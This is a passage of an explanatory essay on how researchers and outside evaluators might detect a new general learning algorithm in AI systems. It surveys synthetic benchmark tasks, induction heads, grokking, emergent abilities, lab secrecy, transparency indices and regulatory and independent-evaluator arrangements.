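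- **Multi-step reasoning.** The model sees links such as "Ann → Raj, Raj → Li, Li → Eva" in a random order, and has to name the person three steps from Ann.

In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) used six such tasks: three versions of recall, selective copying, compressing a sequence into a single token, and memorising fixed facts. They tested 21 designs on two-block networks that trained in minutes. Designs that alternated different kinds of layer beat uniform ones by an average of 8.1 per cent in accuracy.

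To test whether these scores predicted performance at larger scales, they trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Among successive versions of Hyena, an alternative to the transformer, those that did better on the small tasks also predicted ordinary text better for the same amount of computation. The relationship was noisier across different design families, where a researcher looking for an unfamiliar kind of learner would need it most. The rankings also depended on how the text was divided. When the models read single bytes instead of words and word fragments, transformers did worse than all the alternatives.

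Poli and colleagues judged their tasks by how well they predicted loss, so the tasks could inherit the blind spots of loss. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, part 4.1, aims to measure skills that loss does not show. It uses five tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| **Depo** | Follow a chain of links for a given number of steps |
| **Brevo** | List everything that an item depends on, directly or indirectly |
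| **Capo** | Store facts from invented biographies |
| **Mano** | Do arithmetic in several steps using number facts it has memorised |
| **Lano** | Produce sequences that obey an artificial grammar |

The model had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Most networks had 8 or 12 layers, and all designs trained for the same number of steps on the same data. In one version of Depo, the model was given up to 375 items and had to follow up to eight links. A standard transformer got almost nothing right even at four links.

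Allen-Zhu then added "Canon layers", which mix a little information from the three preceding tokens into each token's representation. They increased the number of parameters by at most about half a per cent, and accuracy at eight links rose above 50 per cent. Differences of this size are easy to detect, whereas in ordinary training runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, changing only the random starting values or the order of the data could move benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points, often more than the difference between two designs.

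The tasks also distinguished transformers from linear models, which keep a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier token. When both had Canon layers, linear models stored about 40 per cent more knowledge per parameter, while transformers could follow chains two to four times as long.

### A test of the small tasks at larger scale

Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) checked several of these findings with 64 training runs on ordinary web text. The models had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and trained on one or two trillion tokens, and each of the largest runs cost roughly $100,000.

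Transformers with Canon layers had a higher average score across 13 standard benchmarks than those without them in all eight matched comparisons. At 8 billion parameters, they reached the plain transformer's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about 30 per cent fewer training tokens. The earlier experiment with 100 billion tokens had shown no benefit, either because it used too few tokens or because its data was worse.

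The standard benchmarks still did not reveal the weakness in linear models. To measure recall, Allen-Zhu gave each model five sentences stating people's birth years, scattered through unrelated Wikipedia text, and asked for the first person's birth year. The two models below had 8 billion parameters and were trained with the same learning rate.

| | Linear model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| **Average of 13 benchmarks** | 67.9 | 67.1 |
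| **Birth years recalled amid 2,000 tokens of other text** | 68.2% | 98.2% |

The linear model looks slightly better overall but does worse on tasks that require it to use what it has just read. Prediction loss would not have revealed this weakness either, since every linear model of this size predicted Wikipedia text better than the plain transformer did. The linear models also scored almost perfectly on a popular retrieval test that hides one odd sentence in a long text, probably because an odd sentence is easier to keep track of than an ordinary one.

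Another test added one step of reasoning. The model read three people's birth years, then three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and had to complete a sentence giving Bob's year. Guessing would score 33 per cent. The largest transformers scored about 50 per cent, and all the other models scored close to chance. Even after spending $100,000 on each design, a developer could not have used this test to choose between most of them, whereas the small artificial tasks had already shown differences between them. These were base models that had to answer immediately, so a model of this size might still succeed if it could write out its steps.

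This is fairly strong evidence that a well-chosen task requiring little compute can reveal a difference in learning that compute-heavy benchmarks miss. However, the evidence comes mostly from one researcher, who also invented Canon layers, and all the networks were fairly similar to current language models.

The small tasks can help detect a general learner because they require no English or knowledge of the world, so a system that scores zero on every ordinary benchmark could still attempt them. Because each network starts from scratch with a fixed amount of training, Allen-Zhu reads the results as differences in how quickly designs acquire a skill, not as limits on what they could ever learn. But training a new copy for each task doesn't measure transfer between tasks. To test for transfer, a researcher could train one copy on four of the tasks, then compare how many examples it and an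 untrained copy need to learn the fifth. A design that could only learn each task separately would gain little from the earlier training.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

Researchers have also looked inside trained networks for the parts that learn from the input. The best-known part they have found is the induction head, a type of attention head. Attention heads are components of a transformer that carry information from some earlier tokens to the current one, and each layer has many of them.

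Suppose a story mentions "Professor Quibble", and the word "Professor" appears again a page later. In the simplest case, two heads in different layers work together to predict "Quibble":

1. When the network reads the first "Quibble", a head in an earlier layer attaches the information that the preceding word was "Professor".
2. At the second "Professor", the induction head searches for a token with that information attached and finds "Quibble".
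3. The induction head makes "Quibble" more probable as the next word.

To find induction heads, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, gave models random sequences of tokens and then repeated them. They looked for heads that attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and made it more probable. Because the sequences were random, knowledge of language could not help the models predict the repeated tokens. Induction heads also work on names the model has never seen, so they are a limited but real method of learning from the input.

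"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. If a model's loss is 3.0 on the 50th token and 2.6 on the 500th, the score is −0.4, and a more negative score means that the model benefits more from what it has read. The paper tracks 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, the score improved abruptly early on, just as induction heads formed. These are attention heads that find earlier occurrences of the current token and predict that what followed it then will follow again. Changing the architecture so that the heads formed earlier or later shifted the timing of the improvement to match. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

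Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They considered the evidence strong for small attention-only models, but for large models it was mainly that the heads and the ability appeared together. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a direct test in somewhat larger models, using artificial sequences the models had to learn to predict. Disabling all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance, while disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but still did better than chance, so either it had other ways to learn the sequences or the researchers had not found all the relevant heads.

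Olsson and colleagues found that some induction heads copy text word for word and also match patterns that are only similar, which could help a model continue a list of translations. It is much less clear how much this explains about learning the rules of an unfamiliar game. The score based on the 50th and 500th tokens does not answer that question, since a model can predict later words better just by recognizing that the text is a recipe.

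### Progress that a test score hides

A network can learn something important while its score stays flat. The clearest example is grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly gets them right.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. They worked out that the trained networks represent each number as a rotation around a circle, combine the rotations and read off the result. Once they knew this method, they could measure how far it had developed at each point in training.

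The study found that the network learned in three phases. It memorised its examples, then gradually built the general method alongside the memorised answers, and finally removed those answers. The test score rose suddenly, even though the general method had been growing for some time. In this case, somebody with the right internal measurement could have detected the ability developing before the test score rose.

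But Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure only because they had already studied a finished network. To use such a measurement as a warning, a researcher would have to know in advance how the network would solve the problem. That may be possible when smaller models have already learned the same ability in the same way, but it is harder for an ability that no model has yet shown.

A sudden rise can also come from how a test is scored. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) replied that some of these jumps come from the choice of metric.

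For example, suppose a test asks for sums with ten-digit answers and gives credit only if every digit is right. Four successive models get each digit right 50, 70, 90 and 98 per cent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, they get the whole answer right about 0.1, 3, 35 and 82 per cent of the time. The first two models seem unable to add, and the third seems to have acquired the ability suddenly. Scoring each digit separately would have shown steady progress.

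Giving partial credit therefore takes little extra work and can provide earlier warning, but it does not smooth every jump. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), some jumps remain under continuous metrics. One reason is that some models can learn a skill while others of the same design and size, trained from different random starting values, do not. If 10 per cent of training runs succeed at one size and 60 per cent at the next, the average over many runs rises gradually, but a developer who can afford only one large run sees either success or failure. If that run fails, another run of the same system might still have acquired the skill.

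### How far can researchers see into a frontier model?

Nanda and colleagues explained a network that did one kind of arithmetic, but the leading language models do thousands of things, and researchers understand only a small part of how. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

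Researchers can study particular functions in large models. One paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* describes the geometric structures a model uses in a counting task, and another reports evidence that models can, to some extent, detect their own internal states. These functions are much narrower than the faculties that a cognitive test battery measures, and knowing how a model counts does not explain how it learns.

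Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand a network's mechanisms completely, from pragmatic interpretability, which aims to produce useful safety measures and tests them on smaller tasks that stand in for the real problem. Neel Nanda described his team's move to the pragmatic approach in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, which covers testing interpretability work on tasks that address safety problems in current models.

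Some of the methods that Barez and colleagues survey translate a network's internal activity into ordinary language. If a model's activity while solving a puzzle translates to "this is from a well-known benchmark", a tester has reason to suspect contamination. If the activity translates to a hypothesis about a game's rules, the model may be working them out. But a translation describes what the model is representing at one moment, so the tester would still have to find out how the model arrived at that representation and whether it affected the answer.

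Full explanations of models' internal mechanisms may still become possible, especially if AI systems take over more of the research. For now, nobody can count on reading a model's general learning capability directly from its parameters.

### What would show a general learning procedure?

A model that learns many unfamiliar tasks might use one general procedure or many separate skills, each suited to one kind of task. Both kinds of model could get the same scores on every existing test, but the one with a general procedure would be more likely to cope with something completely new. They differ in how they learn, so telling them apart calls for evidence from inside the network.

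An experiment might test a model on learning five things invented after its training ended: a language, a card game, a set of grid puzzles, a filing system and a programming language. If practice raises the model's score by 40 points on each, researchers could then find the components that are active whenever the model is learning, and disable them. If the gain drops to 5 points on all five tasks while the model's existing skills hardly change, those components probably support learning in general. If the gain disappears only for the two languages, the components seem more specialised.

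Researchers would need to disable the same number of other components as a control, as in the induction-head experiment. They should also repeat the test on a sixth task, chosen after they had identified the components, in case those components happened to matter only for the first five. The evidence would be stronger still if strengthening the components made the model learn faster on all six.

Nobody has convincingly identified a general learning procedure in a frontier model by disabling parts of the model, and such a result would be hard to interpret. A model that can no longer look back at its input cannot learn from it, but that does not show that looking back is a learning procedure. Researchers could check for this problem by also testing the disabled model on familiar tasks with equally long inputs. However, a general learning procedure may well share components with ordinary reading,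 so failure on the familiar tasks would not rule out that the disabled parts belong to one.

Networks can also have several components that serve the same function, so disabling one set may change little even when that set normally performs most of that function. Researchers with only a partial map of the network could not tell whether the remaining learning came from a spare copy of the same procedure or from a different one.

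The choice between one procedure and many skills may be too simple. Induction heads apply one simple rule to any material, and a large model might learn by combining this rule with hundreds of others, some broad and some narrow. Researchers would learn more by asking how many unrelated tasks each rule helps with, and how well the rules work together on a task that none of them fits exactly.

Some of the learning may happen outside the network. An agent that saves and reuses programs relies on its harness as well as its model, and a system that improves through further training relies on the training algorithm. Even a perfect map of the network's parameters would leave out the harness and the training algorithm. For these systems, the learning curve on new tasks is a better measure because it includes the contribution of every part.

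## What open publication reveals and conceals

People outside a company can plot a system's learning curve or disable parts of its network only if the company has released what the experiment needs. Developers often publish only some parts of their work, and each part allows different checks.

| What the developer publishes | What an outside evaluator can do with it |
|---|---|
| **Method** (a description of the algorithm) | Rebuild the learner at a small scale and see how quickly it learns unrelated tasks |
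| **Code** | Do the same without guessing at missing details, and look for built-in knowledge of the tasks |
| **Weights** (the trained model's parameters) | Fine-tune the model, measure its loss on new text, and study its internal mechanisms |
| **Training measurements** | See how fast error falls with more data, and notice a change of pace |
| **Evaluation results** | Compare systems on the tests the developer chose to report |
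| **Test items** | Find faulty questions and judge which abilities the test requires |

An evaluator of an ordinary language model usually gets the most from its published weights. Ivanov could compare the losses of 19 models on the same text because their weights were public. The trained copies of a new kind of learner may know almost nothing, so an evaluator would get more from the method and the code, which make it possible to train new copies on unfamiliar tasks. Evaluation results are the easiest to publish but the least reliable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report.

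Partial releases limit these checks. Someone who has a model's weights but not its training data can't easily tell whether the model learned a task during the test or had already been trained on it. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the term "open-washing" for models that are open in name only. Academic papers are often incomplete too. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined 56,800 AI papers and found that the share of empirical papers documenting at least five of its reproducibility variables rose from 8 per cent in 2014 to 43 per cent in 2024. But 27 per cent of papers used open data without sharing code.

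### When silence is a signal

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. Germany invaded the following year, and Flerov joined the army. *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, an encyclopedia biography, reports that he kept trying to follow foreign research on uranium. Articles had appeared regularly before the war, but they had stopped. He concluded that foreign governments had classified the work because they were building an atomic bomb.

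The historian David Holloway tells the story in *Stalin and the Bomb*. Flerov's inference was correct, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet bomb programme. The letter's influence is less clear. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that Stalin may never have seen it. Soviet intelligence had meanwhile obtained the Maud Report, in which a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible. But Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for wartime science, later recalled Flerov's letters as an essential factor in the government's decision.

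Flerov could infer from the missing papers that a project existed, but not how far it had got or how the bomb would work. The Soviet Union learned much of that from spies. American physicists might also have stopped publishing because they had moved to other war work, as most Soviet physicists did in 1941, when Soviet nuclear research stopped.

The strength of such an inference depends on how likely the silence would be if nobody had anything to hide:

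odds after = odds before × P(silence | secret advance) / P(silence | no secret advance)

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a secret advance, or odds of 1 to 9. If researchers would stop publishing 90 per cent of the time after an advance and 10 per cent of the time otherwise, silence multiplies the odds by nine, which raises the chance to 50 per cent. If they would stop publishing 75 per cent of the time even without an advance, silence multiplies the odds by only 1.2, which raises the chance to about 12 per cent.

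AI today looks more like the second case, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study of 317 AI start-ups that had reached valuations above $1 billion. More than half had never played a leading role in a scientific paper or preprint. OpenAI received nearly 40 per cent of all citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more papers that qualified for the study. The study overstates the companies' secrecy because it did not count blog posts and technical reports, where many of them now announce their results.

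Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher quoted in the report, says that drug companies can publish their findings and still protect them with patents, while AI companies often gain little from publishing. Google published the transformer in 2017 and patented parts of it, but competitors built their businesses on the design without paying Google.

A company may also publish nothing because it has no good results to report. John Ioannidis, the Stanford researcher who led the study of start-ups, had earlier pointed out the lack of peer-reviewed research from Theranos, a blood-testing company that turned out to have committed fraud.

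A change in what a group publishes is more informative than general secrecy. If a group had published regularly on a new learning algorithm and then stopped, while its papers on other subjects kept appearing, an evaluator would have a good reason to ask why. The group might have stopped only because it had found a product to sell, so the evaluator would need other evidence, such as whom it was hiring or how much computing power it was buying. Purchases of computing power would be little help in detecting the learner that Byrnes expects, because it would need hardly any.

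### How open the leading developers are

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about how their main models are built and used. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that it then fell to about 41.

| Group | Companies | Average score in 2025 |
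|---|---|---|
| **Top** | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| **Middle** | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| **Bottom** | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, but an evaluator looking for an unexpectedly capable system would be more interested in the middle group of companies. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far their training data overlapped with the tests they reported, which is a serious gap for anyone trying to measure learning.

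The fall in the average score probably exaggerates the decline in transparency. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the criteria. That edition also scored some secretive companies for the first time, and Wan and colleagues compiled the information on six companies that did not submit reports. The scores are also a year old. They cover models listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), including o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced.

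Some developers now disclose less about their models. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford University (2025) reports that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 late. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of parameters, dataset size or training time for several of their largest systems.

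AI companies began to be more secretive about their research several years ago. In early 2024, Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that leading firms had asked employees to keep their achievements secret and sometimes to stop publishing papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of papers with industry funding had fallen by 14 per cent since 2020, and suggests that companies may be moving to their own channels. Judging by the headline of ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), secrecy also seems to extend to alternatives to language models such as world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change.

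Outsiders can now see more of what the leading systems achieve, but less of how their developers build them. In late 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers by an internal model and then published its loss curve, and Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's curve.

### Models that stay inside the company

Published information about released models can also be out of date, because companies keep stronger ones internally. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's loss chart shows a further gap between GPT-6.2 and its next internal model. In October 2026, Google announced that Gemini 4 Carbon had come first on a leading benchmark index, but ordinary users could not try it at the time, as Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *AI #192*. When a company publishes a score, people at least learn that such a model exists.

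The gap could widen if AI systems become good enough to do AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what companies would do with such models. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep the models internal and four expected a public release. A company could use an internal model to speed up its own research, or sell a weaker version and keep the full one. Some interviewees saw pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks by employees and a culture of boasting.

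Bengio and Stix (2025), in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, call private internal development a serious threat to society. Such development weakens every kind of evidence that depends on access to a model, because outsiders can't elicit the abilities of a system they can't use.

Byrnes goes further and expects that nobody will deploy the new kind of learner before it becomes superintelligent, perhaps not even inside the company that builds it. It would need so little computing power that its developers would not have to earn money from it quickly. Their engineers would do better to spend their time improving it than turning the current version into a product. If he is right, outsiders will get no warning from a released product, and published research may be their only early evidence.

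### Work that is public but overlooked

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that progress towards general AI comes from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their results as preprints on arXiv and as code on GitHub. If so, an evaluator could read about the decisive algorithm years before it did anything impressive, but would struggle to recognise its importance.

Experts can miss a good idea even when it is presented to them directly. In October 1940 two young physicists in Kharkiv, Viktor Maslov and Vladimir Shpinel, sent the Soviet defence ministry a design for a uranium bomb. According to Plokhy's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, they proposed separating portions of uranium with barriers that an explosion would remove. Designers of the first American bomb considered something similar. The Kharkiv design had flaws, but the ministry's experts dismissed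 the general idea as well, rejecting the proposal as unrealistic. The head of the Soviet uranium commission called practical use of atomic energy a distant aim.

Searching by topic may also fail. Byrnes complains that many researchers trying to replace language models describe their work in terms that suggest safety, such as "controllability", "robustness" or "interpretability", though he thinks most of them are sincere. Citation counts are not much better. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* found that industry-funded papers attract more citations and tend to cite one another, so a useful algorithm from an obscure group might have very few citations.

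Rare results are hard to pick out, even for a fairly good reviewer. Suppose researchers publish 100,000 AI papers in a year and ten of them describe an important advance in general learning. A reviewer who flags nine of the ten and mistakenly flags 1 per cent of the rest will flag about 1,009 papers, of which only nine are important.

The evaluator could then test the flagged algorithms instead of judging them from the papers. Allen-Zhu's small artificial tasks would suit this. If each test cost $200, the whole set would cost about $200,000. If the test passed eight of the nine important algorithms and 1 per cent of the others, about 18 papers would remain, few enough for experts to study closely.

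These invented error rates may be optimistic, but the approach seems promising. AI agents could do much of the work, though they would still need usable code or a complete description of each algorithm. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* notes that papers are often too unstructured for automatic reproduction. An algorithm might also fail the test because it works well only at a larger scale or in a richer environment. The evaluator could reduce this risk by retesting, at a larger size, the algorithms whose results improved most with extra training.

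### The case for and against publishing

Publishing a powerful new learning algorithm lets outsiders repeat the experiments, find mistakes and prepare for what the system might do, but it also gives them the method. Byrnes sees no good way out of this dilemma. If others learn how the algorithm works, he expects progress to be too fast for anyone to act on a warning. If the discoverers keep it secret, he thinks there can be no public risk assessment or widespread safety research.

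Some historical evidence supports secrecy. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris to delay a paper on the neutrons that uranium releases when it splits. The paper appeared on 22 April and indicated that a chain reaction was possible. A week later, German scientists met under the education ministry to organise research on fission. The German army took over the project in September, after several scientists wrote to it about military uses. Delaying the paper might have held up the German work, but probably not for long, because the discovery of fission was already public and physicists in several countries were looking for the same effect.

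If Byrnes is right that a gaming graphics processor is enough to train a human-level system, publishing the method could let tens of thousands of people or groups do so. He thinks secrecy could slow this down only if a single group was far ahead and used its lead for careful testing, and he expects that to gain months at most. Publishing a method that requires a huge data centre would spread the danger less, since few organisations could use it.

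One argument for openness is that outsiders often find what developers have missed. Kojima and colleagues, who did not work at OpenAI, discovered that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt sharply raised an OpenAI model's arithmetic scores. They needed only permission to use the model, not its weights or the details of its training. Outsiders also correct exaggerated claims. If only the company that built a system has access to it, the public has to accept the company's estimate of what the system can do and its judgement of whether it has tested enough.

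Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing a result does more to help people misuse it or to help people protect against misuse. In computer security, disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more, because the manufacturer can write one fix and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers can't assume the same of their own results. The balance depends on whether attackers would have found the method anyway, whether they have the skill to use it, and whether an effective defence exists that people can adopt quickly.

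The case for publishing a general learning algorithm is weak, because many people would have the skill to run it and nobody could distribute a repair. Defenders would benefit mainly because more people would have more time to study the algorithm, but publication would also shorten that time by speeding up everyone else's work. The case is much stronger for a model already in wide use, since secrecy would mostly prevent scrutiny. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist quoted by 许, thinks either publishing or hiding AI research could hasten the development of dangerous models.

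A company can also publish some things and withhold others. It could report that a new system had learned five unfamiliar tasks from 50 examples each without explaining how the system works. Outsiders would then know that such a system exists, though they would have to trust the report or send someone to check it. But the report would also help competitors, as OpenAI's loss figures do. According to Peierls, Soviet scientists benefited from knowing in advance that an atomic bomb would work.

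*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* discusses storing time-stamped findings in private repositories. Such a record could later prove what a company had discovered and when, so its researchers could get credit without publishing. It could also help an investigator check whether the company knew about a dangerous ability before reporting it. However, outsiders would learn nothing until the company opened the repository or an authority required it to.

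### Why test questions are hard to publish or hide

Publishing a test's questions makes contamination more likely, but if the questions are private, nobody else can check whether the answers are right or whether the test measures what its makers claim. OpenAI could examine the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and found that the benchmark rejected many working repairs. If the tasks had been private, people might have gone on counting those repairs as failures.

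An independent auditor can reduce both problems. The test's makers let the auditor examine the questions under a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor publishes only an assessment of their quality. The auditor does not have to check every question. If 5 per cent of 1,000 questions are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a better than 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the auditor finds none, it can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent are faulty.

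The auditor should also check the scoring and how the testers ran the model. The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles were sound, but the standard software discarded the model's reasoning between moves, and an audit of the puzzles alone would have missed that.

Private questions may not stay private, because testers who use a model over the internet send the questions to the company's computers. The company can promise not to keep them, but outsiders cannot easily verify this. A stricter arrangement would run the model on computers that neither side fully controls, so that the company does not see the questions and the testers cannot copy the model. A simpler one is to use each set of questions once, then publish it and write a new set. Everyone can then check the old questions, while the new ones are still unfamiliar. This takes more work, especially for tests of learning, where every question may need a newly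 invented game or language.

### What laws and inside evaluators would reveal

Governments and companies are trying several alternatives to full publication. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework, as well as a report when they release a new model. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Officials could find out that a company considered an unreleased model dangerous, but probably not how quickly the model learned.

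The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, so the Commission may hear about a model before its training ends. But the Act mostly applies to models that companies put on the market. A developer that uses a new system only for its own research might not have to provide the technical documents or the summary of training data that the law requires for commercial models.

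A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argues that the framework works like a licensing system in practice. Government testers could use the model directly, so they might find abilities that its developer had missed. Thirty days is enough for many elicitation experiments but short for studying whether a system retains and builds on what it learns. Testers would not see systems that developers never planned to release, and the public would learn only what the government chose to disclose.

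*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a more intrusive arrangement in which evaluators would work inside the leading laboratories and the law would also require risk assessments and outside testing. The evaluators could watch a model during training, compare its learning curve with those of earlier models, and ask for experiments the company had not run. Of the four arrangements, this one has by far the best chance of detecting general learning capability before release.

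In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's, without waiting for a law to require it. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic says it can't publish all of its safety information because some would help malicious users and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. It hopes the evaluators will publish evidence and conclusions instead.

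| Arrangement | What it could reveal about an unreleased system | Who would find out |
|---|---|---|
| **California's law** | The company's own assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | State officials |
| **EU AI Act** | That a model has reached or will reach the computing threshold | European Commission |
| **June 2026 order** | Abilities that testers find shortly before release | US government |
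| **Evaluators inside companies** | Learning curves, internal test results and abilities during training | The evaluators, and the public if they may publish |

How much the public learns from evaluators with inside access depends on their contracts. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), the ideas under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Such a ban would protect secrets but also prevent the same person from comparing two companies' systems.

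Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it removes secret details but doesn't approve whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts. Such disclosure is a useful safeguard because readers then know that something is missing. But training measurements, which are some of the best evidence of how well a system learns, are also among the details companies most want to protect.

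Funding is another difficulty, because Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better, and that this work has no standards yet. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reports doubts about the science behind outside evaluation. Even a fully independent evaluator with full access could miss a general learner if the tests measured only what the model already knew.

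All four arrangements are designed for large companies and, in the case of the two laws, for very large training runs. Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system of the kind he expects would take about 2 × 10²² operations, which is one five-hundredth of the EU's threshold and one five-thousandth of California's. A small group could train such a system without notifying anyone, and no outside evaluator would be present. Unless the group had published its method or code, outsiders would have almost nothing to examine.
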